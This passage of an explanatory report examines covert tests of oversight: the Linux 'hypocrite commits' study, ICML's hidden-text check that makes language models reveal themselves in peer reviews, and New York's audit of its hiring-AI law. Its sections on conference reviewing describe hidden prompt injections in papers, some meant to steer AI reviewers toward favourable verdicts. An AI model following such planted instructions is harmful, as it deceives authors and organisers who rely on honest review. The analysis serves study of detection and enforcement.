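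The latest known dispute is over who may read the results. The DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, ran another round of covert tests and raised concerns that a 2025 relaxation of the screening rules had outpaced the technology, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. His office completed its classified report in November 2025, and the department had until 30 January to respond, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. But in September Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had restricted access to the findings. In a letter quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-Trump chief caused 'serious vulnerabilities' to security with TSA report lies*, Cuffari asked her to lift the restriction so that his office could work with TSA, which would have to fix any problems. Noem testified under oath that the department had already implemented all of the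 report's recommendations, which Cuffari disputed in a memo to TSA's leaders on 4 March 2026.

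## Deliberately flawed patches sent to the Linux kernel

In August 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, covertly tested whether Linux kernel reviewers would approve deliberately flawed code that they sent to the kernel's developers. The developers had not agreed to a test, and Wu and Lu had no authority over the review, unlike the government testers at airports, who worked for bodies with authority over the screening.

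### How a change gets into the kernel

Anyone can propose a change to the kernel by emailing a *patch*, a short piece of altered code, to a public mailing list. Other developers comment on it, and the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel accepts or rejects it. An accepted patch becomes a *commit*, an entry in the kernel's permanent record of changes. Some reviewers are volunteers, and others are paid by companies that depend on Linux.

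Reviewers can't check everything. Confirming a reported bug means repeating the analysis the contributor claims to have done, as one reader explained in a comment on Edge (2021), *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, an article in the Linux news outlet LWN. The reader thought Linux would barely have got past its earliest versions if everyone had to do that. Reviewers therefore trust contributors a little, and contributors risk their reputations in return. Contributors also have to sign a legal statement about the code they submit, and the project does not normally accept anonymous work.

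### Five emails from two invented people

*Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes a plan meant to keep the test safe. Wu and Lu would send three small bug fixes, each of which also introduced a new bug. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would point out the new bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. They said the maintainers had confirmed in all three cases that they would not apply the flawed patches.

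The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the kernel, has a Technical Advisory Board of senior developers. The board reviewed the mailing list emails in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) and found five patches under two false names, one of which was James Bond.

| Sent | Patch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Apparently a genuine fix, sent from a false account by accident | The maintainer ignored it, knowing by then that the name was false |
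| 9 August | Flawed | Maintainers quickly rejected it |
| 20 August | Meant to be flawed, but valid | The maintainer accepted it |
| 20 August | Flawed | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections, which the researchers ignored |
| 21 August | Flawed | The maintainer found it incorrect and suggested another approach, and the researchers apologised |

The maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, but three cases are too few to show that their miss rate is low. They did not always reject the patches for the bugs the researchers had planted, according to the LWN update quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, so Mason and colleagues were too generous in concluding that the review process had "worked as intended". Developers had also recognised "James Bond" as a false name while reviewing the patch of 9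 August, and a real attacker would probably have chosen a more believable name.

The patch that maintainers accepted raises the most doubt about whether the study's design was safe. Wu and Lu had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works, so the patch did not contain the bug they meant to introduce. They asked about the patch only after the maintainer had accepted it. If the bug had been real, someone would have had to remove it from the kernel, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

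### An ethics ruling after the experiment

Wu and Lu described the test in a paper on what they called "hypocrite commits". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper in November 2020. All four reviewers recommended acceptance, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but the programme committee later admitted that nobody followed it up (IEEE S&P, 2021).

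Lu then posted the abstract on Twitter, and other researchers objected. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists asked the conference to reconsider. They wrote that members of the kernel's core team seemed not to have heard of the study and were struggling to assess its effects because the malicious patches were not marked as such.

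Wu and Lu had assumed that they were studying a process, not people, and had not consulted their university's IRB before the experiment. The conference's chairs told them to do so. In December the IRB agreed that this was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. Two years earlier, Portland State's board had taken the opposite view of Boghossian's fake papers, although both studies deceived reviewers to see what they would approve.

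The programme committee later read the IRB documents and concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The chairs had relied on the IRB, which had relied on the researchers' own description. The committee also said that asking for a ruling so late was a mistake. By December the IRB could no longer protect the maintainers from the deception, though it could still have required a debriefing.

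### The ban

On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki, another member of Lu's group, sent some poor patches to the kernel. Two developers questioned them within days. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, accused the group of sending "known-invalid patches" to test reviewers for another paper. Pakki said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool whose "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman did not believe him and asked maintainers to reject contributions from the university by default. He also proposed removing 190 of its earlier commits and checking another 68 by hand.

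Kroah-Hartman was wrong about the April patches. The University of Minnesota said in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) that the group had sent them in good faith, though they were superfluous and of poor quality. Kees Cook, a member of the advisory board, wrote on 22 April that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be honest. A week later, Kroah-Hartman was still attributing "bad faith" to commits from the university's addresses. When another developer, Pavel Machek, asked whether the community owed the researchers an apology, Cook (2021) agreed that the wording should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones, but left any apology to Kroah-Hartman.

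The suspicion was still understandable, because the group had deceived the maintainers once and had not told them which patches were fake. To an outsider, bad patches submitted in good faith from a weak tool look much like bad patches from a second experiment.

The university suspended the research on 21 April. Wu, Lu and Pakki apologised three days later in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021). On 26 April, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper so that they would not benefit from it and others would not copy its method. The conference's chairs had been about to hold a vote on retracting it.

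### What the audit counted

Developers then reviewed 435 commits connected with the university, and the advisory board published the results on 5 May.

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or removed | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code around them had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |

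The 39 commits in the second row include the valid patch from August 2020, which the board wanted removed because it was submitted under a false name. None of the others came from the covert test. That leaves 38 + 25 + 1 = 64 honest mistakes. Excluding the valid patch and the last 21 commits that were old or irrelevant, 64 of the remaining 413, or about 15%, were faulty.

This is stronger evidence about kernel review than the covert test. Reviewers stopped all three deliberate bugs but had let through 64 accidental ones, only 25 of which are known to have been corrected before the dispute. Nobody counted the faulty patches that maintainers had rejected, so the 15% does not show how often reviewers miss a faulty patch. The figure also covers only one research group, many of whose patches came from experimental bug-finding projects, so other contributors may do better or worse.

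### Was there anything left to learn?

Wu and Lu thought the test was worthwhile because many people depend on Linux and, they argued, have a right to know the risks. They had found and fixed more than a thousand kernel bugs, and believed that exposing the problem would encourage others to build better tools for checking patches. Lu had also helped to show in 2013 that a malicious app could get through Apple's review, and they wrote that Apple strengthened its defences soon afterwards. They kept each patch under five lines to save maintainers' time, and contributed fixes for three real bugs.

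The researchers acknowledged that kernel developers already knew patches could introduce bugs, by accident or on purpose. The conference's reviewers had also noted that the idea of a malicious contributor was not new. In the same paper, the researchers analysed 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs, which was enough to show that review sometimes fails and to look for reasons. Nobody knew how often patch reviewers would miss a deliberate bug, and three attempts could not establish the rate.

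The programme committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have had at least as much scientific value and done much less harm. A simulation would also have allowed many more trials, including sound patches to measure false alarms. But it would probably have been less realistic, because developers in a simulation know that someone is studying them and may show the same know-do gap as doctors.

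### Who paid for it

The maintainers complained mainly that the study wasted their time. One reviewer had tried to teach an apparent beginner how to correct a patch, but the beginner was a researcher who already knew it was wrong. Mason and colleagues describe reviewers' time as the scarcest resource in the community. Wu and Lu admitted wasting some of it and said they had found no better way to run the study.

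The clean-up took far more work than the test. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping with the review. The ban also covered people at the university who had nothing to do with the study. New contributors may also have suffered, since one maintainer told Lu he was now "much less inclined" to accept minor fixes from strangers.

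Kroah-Hartman's reaction caused some of this extra work. Another LWN commenter complained that he had acted alone and made work for other maintainers, when he could have taken his suspicions to the advisory board. But a prompt debriefing would probably have prevented most of the work. If Wu and Lu had privately given the board a list of the test patches in August 2020, the developers would have had far less reason to suspect hundreds of patches submitted in good faith. The researchers say they reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper, but they left out the flawed patches. They later explained that publishing these would identify the maintainers who had replied. That was a reason to keep the list from the public, but not from the maintainers. The researchers released the list on 27 April 2021, after asking the people in the email threads for consent.

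### Could the project's leaders have consented?

In their open letter, the researchers said they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches. That is a good reason not to ask every reviewer, but they could have asked a few leaders. By the time they withdrew the paper, Wu and Lu had come to think community leaders should approve the goals and methods of such a study beforehand.

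A leader who knew about the test could have blocked any flawed patch that a reviewer approved and told everyone afterwards which patches were fake. It is less clear whether a leader could have consented to the deception on the reviewers' behalf. One LWN commenter pointed out that employers routinely send their staff fake phishing emails without asking each employee. Another replied that someone senior approves those exercises, and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems. Kernel reviewers had not agreed to any comparable terms with the project.

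It was also unclear who could speak for the maintainers. Critics on LWN questioned whether Kroah-Hartman had the power to ban a university or the right to speak for all maintainers. If that was uncertain, it was also uncertain whether anyone could volunteer them for an experiment. The advisory board was perhaps the best candidate, but its members also review patches, and those who knew about the test could not have served as subjects.

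Maier (2021) suggested a way around this on a security mailing list. Researchers could recruit willing maintainers and put the sabotaged code in a time-locked escrow, which would reveal it after a set period. The check would be unannounced, but the reviewers would have consented to it. Volunteers might be unusually careful, and they would be more alert at first, so the researchers would need to wait and to spread a few test patches among many genuine ones. Linux users could not consent under any of these schemes, so someone who can stop a merge has to know about the test.

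An AI company that wants to test its own safety reviewers is in much the same position as the employer that sends its staff test phishing emails, because both can include such tests in their terms of employment. Unpaid reviewers of research papers are more like the kernel's maintainers.

### What changed

Kroah-Hartman sent the last corrections to the university's faulty commits in May, for version 5.13 of the kernel, according to Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches*. The advisory board promised a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* that the board also advised the university to have an experienced developer check patches and research proposals before they left the department, and warned that the university's patches would have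 a "chilly reception" until it did so. By 9 May, Cook was thanking the group for its earlier bug fixes and discussing how to mentor researchers.

The university's computer science department began to develop training for people who study open-source projects and other online communities. The Linux Foundation asked the university to go further and ensure that future IRB reviews of experiments on people would normally require those people's consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. A strict version of that rule would prohibit most covert tests, though "normally" leaves room for exceptions.

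The conference made the most specific changes. For 2022, it planned a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, and a box on the review form for ethical concerns, so that passing remarks would no longer be overlooked. IRB approval would not exempt a paper. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) credits the Linux study with helping to trigger the field's recent attention to ethics. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside an earlier controversy over Encore, a study of internet censorship that critics feared had put users in repressive countries at risk.

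## AI conferences and their reviewers

In early 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were keeping to the agreement. Unlike the Linux researchers, they had authority over the reviewers they tested. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are the three leading conferences in machine learning. All three publish full papers, and acceptance can count for as much as journal publication.

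ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). To find enough reviewers, it requires each paper to have a *reciprocal reviewer*, usually one of its authors, who reviews other submissions. Many reviewers are therefore busy people reviewing out of obligation, and a language model can write a plausible review in seconds.

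### How the check worked

ICML adopted two policies for 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. Under the no-AI policy, reviewers could not use them at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under the limited-AI policy, they could use a model to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Submitters insisted on the no-AI policy for 29% of the papers in the main track. Half of the reviewers who stated a preference said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports that nobody who strongly preferred the limited-AI policy was assigned to the no-AI policy.

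The check had five steps:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added text to the paper's file that a human reader would not see. It instructed any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. When the reviews came in, a program searched each one for the two phrases assigned to that paper.
4. A person read every flagged review to rule out innocent explanations. For example, a reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and quoted it as a warning.
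5. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews by people under the no-AI policy. If a flagged reviewer was a reciprocal reviewer, they also *desk-rejected* that person's own submissions, which means turning them down without judging their merits.

In March 2026 Agarwal and colleagues reported that they had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. The post at first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, but the organisers corrected this on 26 March. The program had found both phrases in more than half of the reviews written by each of 51 people, and ICML removed these people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

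### The chance of a false accusation

A list of 170,000 phrases contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs. Suppose that an innocent reviewer's text happens to contain m phrases from the list. Those phrases form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that the organisers drew one of those pairs is:

m(m − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

The chance is about one in 14.4 billion if the review contains two listed phrases, and still only about one in 76 million if it contains twenty.

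ICML had about 53,000 reviews under the no-AI policy. Adding up each review's chance of a false accusation gives an upper bound on the probability of at least one, which the organisers put at one in 10,000. The formula gives that figure if every review contains about eight phrases from the list (53,000 × 8 × 7 / 28.9 billion).

The calculation assumes only that the organisers drew the phrases at random and that an innocent reviewer's wording could not depend on the draw, so it holds however people write. This matters because, as Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, explain in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, a detector that looks for phrases typical of AI will repeatedly accuse a person who naturally writes that way. A random draw can't single anyone out for their writing style, even if some of the phrases are common. A reviewer who has seen the hidden text breaks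 the second assumption, which is why a person had to read every flagged review.

The developers also tried single-phrase versions of the method on old reviews. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues report no false alarms among 28,028 human-written reviews from ICLR 2021 and 10,022 from ICLR 2024. By the "three over n" rule, this trial alone would be compatible with about four false alarms in 53,000 reviews, but the random draw gives a much stronger guarantee.

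By comparison, an ordinary AI-text detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 530 of 53,000 human-written reviews. But even a flag that is never wrong proves only that the review contains text from a language model. Agarwal and colleagues state that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### How many reviewers broke the rule

Since false alarms are so unlikely, 795 is a safe minimum for the number of reviews that broke the no-AI rule. The true number is almost certainly much higher. The check worked mainly on reviewers who gave the whole file to a language model and pasted its answer into the form. It could miss anyone who rewrote the answer, or who used AI to understand the paper and then wrote the review alone. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always.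 The method was also public for almost the whole review period.

Kim and colleagues also estimated rule-breaking by running an anonymous survey after the conference and by checking a sample of reviews with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Evidence | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews under the no-AI policy that contained both phrases | 1.5% |
| Hidden phrases | No-AI reviewers with at least one flagged review | About 4.5% |
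| Anonymous survey | No-AI reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews of no-AI papers that it did not classify as human-written | 47.8% |

The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. If the respondents were typical of the rest, about 26% of no-AI reviewers broke the rule (4.5% plus 22.5% of the remaining 95.5%), and the check caught roughly one in six of them. But only about 7% of reviewers answered, and rule-breakers may have been more or less likely than others to do so. Pangram's figure is less reliable as a measure of rule-breaking, because detectors often flag human reviews polished with AI as AI-written.

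The ban still had some effect. ICML randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either one. Pangram classified 48% of reviews from those assigned the no-AI policy as human-written, compared with 35% from those assigned the limited-AI policy.

It is less clear that the ban improved decisions. ICML also took the papers whose authors allowed AI and randomly moved a tenth of them to the no-AI policy. It accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. The check measured whether reviewers kept a promise, not whether they could recognise bad research. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that did test this by planting a flaw at a major machine learning conference. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it. One flaw isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss others, but a conference that wants to know whether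 its review works needs more tests of this kind.

### Objections to the check

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher, called the check a "sting operation" in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026) and complained that the organisers had assumed everyone was cheating. The organisers defended the check by saying that the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, and that a conference has to act against people who violate the trust that reviewing depends on. ICML had warned in its published policy that reviewers who broke the rule could lose their own submissions, but the policy did not mention hidden text.

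The organisers have the stronger argument. In earlier stings, the kernel maintainers and journal reviewers spent hours on worthless submissions, whereas ICML's reviewers were reading genuine papers that needed reviews anyway. Reviewers who kept their promise lost nothing, and those who wanted to use AI could have asked for the other policy. The rule also protected authors who did not want their unpublished work fed to a language model, which is a reason to enforce it even if it doesn't change the scores.

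The penalties are harder to defend. The reviewer's co-authors had no part in the misconduct and could hardly have prevented it, because reviewing is confidential. ICML had announced beforehand that reviewers who failed in their duties might lose all their papers, so authors had a reason to nominate someone reliable. But a student whose supervisor pasted in an AI-written review could lose a year's work. Barring the reviewer from submitting to future conferences would have put more of the penalty on the person responsible, although it would also have affected that person's later collaborators.

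Recht also predicted that reviewers would check for hidden text the following year. Some survey respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete". Agarwal and colleagues had conceded that it was not difficult to get around and might catch only the most careless reviewers. That makes the 795 flagged reviews more striking, but it also makes the method a poor way to track rule-breaking over time. If a later check flags only 200 reviews, nobody will know whether reviewers have become more honest or more careful. The TSA had the same problem when airport screeners recognised the testers.

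Many respondents preferred to hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they sign, however they produced them. Others suggested that conferences provide an approved language model that logs its use. This would replace a hidden check with open monitoring, but it would not detect reviewers who used a different model.

### The same method at NeurIPS

NeurIPS took up the idea within months. The NeurIPS conference handbook (2026) forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with "unsanctioned" language models, and the organisers hid instructions in the papers to enforce this. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Nihar Shah, who helped to develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, had shared it with the organisers.

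Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that "a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" between a conference and its reviewers. He said the check had also led him to recommend rejecting a paper, because he found hidden text in it and assumed its authors were trying to cheat. He withdrew the recommendation only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about the check online. The committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who marked a paper down without mentioning the reason would not have received that message. Shah said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the check at ICML, because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

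ICML's guarantee against false accusations may not apply to NeurIPS. The Transmitter reports that the hidden text asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which plenty of people would write unprompted. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said she found the same hidden text in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. If every paper carried the same phrases, the chance of a false alarm would depend on how often people use those phrases, and the calculation for ICML would not hold. This would not be a problem if the organisers had drawn the phrases separately for each paper from a long list. The committee told The Transmitter that discussing the details would make the check less effective. There seems to be no published count of the reviewers it caught.

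### Authors who hide text to win good reviews

Auer's mistake was understandable, because some authors do hide instructions in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) described a biomechanics paper whose preprint contained a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review", in tiny text the same colour as the graph behind it. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, found the request while searching for such instructions out of curiosity. It was no longer in the version the journal published, but the publisher retracted the paper.

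The idea seems to have started as a warning. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces it to a tweet from November 2024 and a paper from the following month, both meant to expose the weakness rather than exploit it. Some authors have since used it in self-defence. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, quotes one whose paper was rejected after a review they were fairly sure a language model had written.

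ICML's organisers rejected that excuse in a 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025). They compared such authors to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. In the same statement, the organisers accepted hidden text used only to detect whether a reviewer has used AI.

The two uses have different effects, though they may look identical on the page. The organisers' phrases reveal which reviewers used a language model without changing its verdict. An author's request for praise changes the verdict in the author's favour, and works only if nobody finds out. An author who wanted to test reviewers could ask for a harmless phrase and tell the organisers about it, although with only a few reviews per paper, the test would provide only anecdotal evidence.

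### AI-written papers with and without permission

In 2025, several companies tested conferences by submitting papers that AI had written. Sakana AI asked permission first. According to its publication *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the leaders of ICLR and the organisers of an ICLR workshop agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The workshop's reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. Sakana had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed review.

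One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which averaged above the threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. The workshop's organisers might still have rejected the successful paper, but they made no final decision because Sakana was withdrawing it.

As with GAO's test of three ethics boards, three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. The bar was also fairly low, since such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, while the main conferences accept 20–30%. Even if an AI-written paper had only half an ordinary paper's chance of success, or about one in three, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of the three passed (1 − (2/3)³). Sakana's staff had also picked what they considered the best three papers from a larger number, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

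The experiment therefore showed that an AI system could, in early 2025, produce a paper that reviewers at one workshop would recommend, but it showed much less about the quality of peer review. A paper is not defective merely because AI wrote it, so accepting it is not necessarily a reviewing error. Sakana found mistakes in its papers, including a wrongly attributed citation, but it had not planted them or specified in advance which ones a competent reviewer should catch.

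Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, announced that ICLR workshops had accepted their AI-generated studies. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed that neither company had informed the conference, according to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Several academics accused the companies of using unpaid reviewers for publicity. Autoscience announced its paper's acceptance on 3 March, according to R&D World's (2025) correction to an article that had credited Sakana with the achievement.

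In principle, Intology and Autoscience ran more realistic tests by keeping them secret, because Sakana's reviewers knew about the experiment and may have read every paper more suspiciously than usual. But a company that advertises its own AI system has a strong incentive to announce acceptances and not mention rejections. Sakana's organisers knew how many papers to expect, so they could have contradicted a selective report. Nobody outside Intology and Autoscience could have checked their reports this way. Secrecy also denied the reviewers any choice about whether to spend time on the experiment.

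Sakana's arrangement resolves one question left over from the Linux study, which was whether leaders can consent on behalf of reviewers. The leaders agreed to Sakana's test, and the reviewers were also told enough to be able to refuse. This warning made the test somewhat less realistic, but it applied equally to the human-written and AI-written papers, so comparing their scores was still fair.

The conferences have since tightened their rules. For 2026, ICLR required people to disclose any use of a language model, so a company that secretly submitted AI-written papers would now be breaking an explicit rule. Under a newer ICLR policy, reviewers write an initial report without AI. The organisers may compare it with the final review, and a reviewer whose two texts differ substantially could have all their own papers rejected.

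NeurIPS used Pangram to look for AI-written submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The organisers called the number it flagged "surprisingly high". Pangram had identified only 1% of the papers accepted by ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. The comparison is rough, because accepted papers have already passed review and position papers are a different kind of writing. Audits had found that Pangram wrongly flags less than 0.1% of human-written papers, so false positives alone are unlikely to explain a large number.

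## Government auditors test New York's hiring-AI law and four chatbots

ICML wrote the rule it was enforcing and controlled the papers it used to enforce it. Government auditors usually have less control, because other people run the systems they test. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of how New York City enforces its law on AI in hiring. In November 2026 GAO released a covert test of the four most-used AI chatbots and of the companies' systems for catching misuse.

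### How the hiring law is supposed to work

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

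The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If the tool passes 40% of white candidates and 30% of Black candidates, the *impact ratio* for Black candidates is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law therefore works mainly by making employers tell applicants and the public what they are doing, and it fails if employers publish nothing and nobody notices.

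### Twelve telephone calls

The Comptroller's auditors made twelve test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about AI in hiring. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, only three calls reached DCWP, the agency that could act on them. Operators sent eight callers to the state Labor Department, which does not enforce the city's law, and one back to the employer.

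This was a small mystery-shopper test. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of complaints that don't reach the right place runs from about 43% to 95%. That range is too wide to track improvement from year to year, but even 43% would be a serious fault in a complaint line, so the auditors had enough evidence to ask the city to fix it.

The auditors could not have found this fault in DCWP's files, because DCWP has no record of complaints that 311 sends elsewhere. Someone who read only those files would have seen two complaints in two years, the figure that both RiskTemplate and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article, give. Asking the agency's leaders how the law works would not have helped either. In June 2025, the last month the audit covered, DCWP's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), correctly described the law's requirements to a City Council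 committee, but the people who answered the telephone did not work from her testimony.

### Thirty-two employers, reviewed twice

The auditors also re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among them, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

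If all 17 cases were real violations and included the one DCWP had found, the agency missed 16 of them, or 94%. However, the auditors called them potential violations, and one employer may account for more than one case. If only six were real, the agency would still have missed at least five, or 83%. Employers can also change their websites between reviews, which could explain a few of the differences but hardly all of them.

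This part of the audit was not covert, because the auditors had the legal power to examine DCWP's work and could redo it themselves. Repeating a review avoids the objection that invented test cases are unrealistic, since both sets of reviewers look at the same real employers. But the second reviewer may miss whatever the first one missed for the same reason, which is why the count in the summaries is "at least" 17.

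According to the Comptroller's announcement, republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP missed many violations because it had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post a bias audit. The law exists to prevent these violations.

### Employers that decide the law doesn't apply

Researchers had met the same obstacle the year before. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the bias audits and applicant notices that the law requires them to make public. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

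The more than 95% of employers with no published audit may not all have been breaking the law. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer that counts a tool's score as one factor among several, with no more weight than the others, can decide that it is exempt and doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, using a tool in an exempt way, or using no tool at all.

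*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The students could count the missing audits but couldn't calculate a noncompliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 had to publish an audit. The Comptroller's auditors worked under the same law, which is one reason to be careful with their 17 potential violations.

The audits that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover it and publish nothing. Averaging the published ratios would be the same mistake as judging AI-written papers only by the acceptances that companies chose to announce.

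The city could remove most of this ambiguity by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool. An employer that wrongly claimed an exemption would then be making a false statement, which an auditor could check against the employer's contracts with software vendors.

### Why two complaints are no reassurance

A regulator that receives few complaints may be tempted to infer that there are few violations. That would be reasonable if most victims knew they were victims and most of their complaints arrived. To see what happens otherwise, write V for the number of applicants screened in breach of the law, k for the share of them who realise it, c for the share of those who complain, and r for the share of complaints that reach the agency. The expected number of complaints is:

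V × k × c × r

The test calls suggest that r is about 0.25 for complaints by telephone. Nobody has measured the other three values, so the figures below are invented to show how little can be learned from the final count.

| | Fewer violations | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants screened unlawfully | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Those who realise it | 200 (2%) | 200 (0.2%) |
| Those who complain (5%) | 10 | 10 |
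| Complaints that reach the agency (25%) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Two complaints in two years would be unremarkable in either column. Misrouted helpline calls are not the main problem, because even if every call had reached DCWP, the expected count would have risen from 2.5 to 10 in both columns and the agency still could not have told the columns apart. People can also complain through the agency's website instead of calling 311, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains, so misrouted calls cannot account for all the missing complaints.

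The most important variable is k, the share of applicants who know that software was involved. An employer that posts its audit a month late gives applicants something to complain about. If it posts nothing and sends no notice, an applicant who gets a rejection email can't know that software was involved. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to hear about the mildest violations, because the worst ones produce the fewest complaints.

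AI companies that invite staff or users to report safety problems face the same difficulty. A lack of reports suggests there are few problems only if the company has checked that reports arrive and that people can recognise a problem. Sending test reports is an easy way to check that reports arrive, as the auditors did with their twelve calls.

### What the city promised

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the audit's thirteen recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement, and in August a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the audit among three developments that show where the regulation of hiring software is heading. Such warnings may have persuaded some employers to publish their own bias audits, but nobody seems to have repeated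 the students' count to check.

New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a separate audit from September 2026, in which DiNapoli's office criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. City agencies thus had the same discretion over disclosure as private employers.

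No one has published a repeat of the twelve calls. Repeating them would take a few hours and would show whether 311 now sends complaints to the right place, whereas DCWP's acceptance of a recommendation shows only what the agency intends to do.

### Four chatbots and some undercover customers

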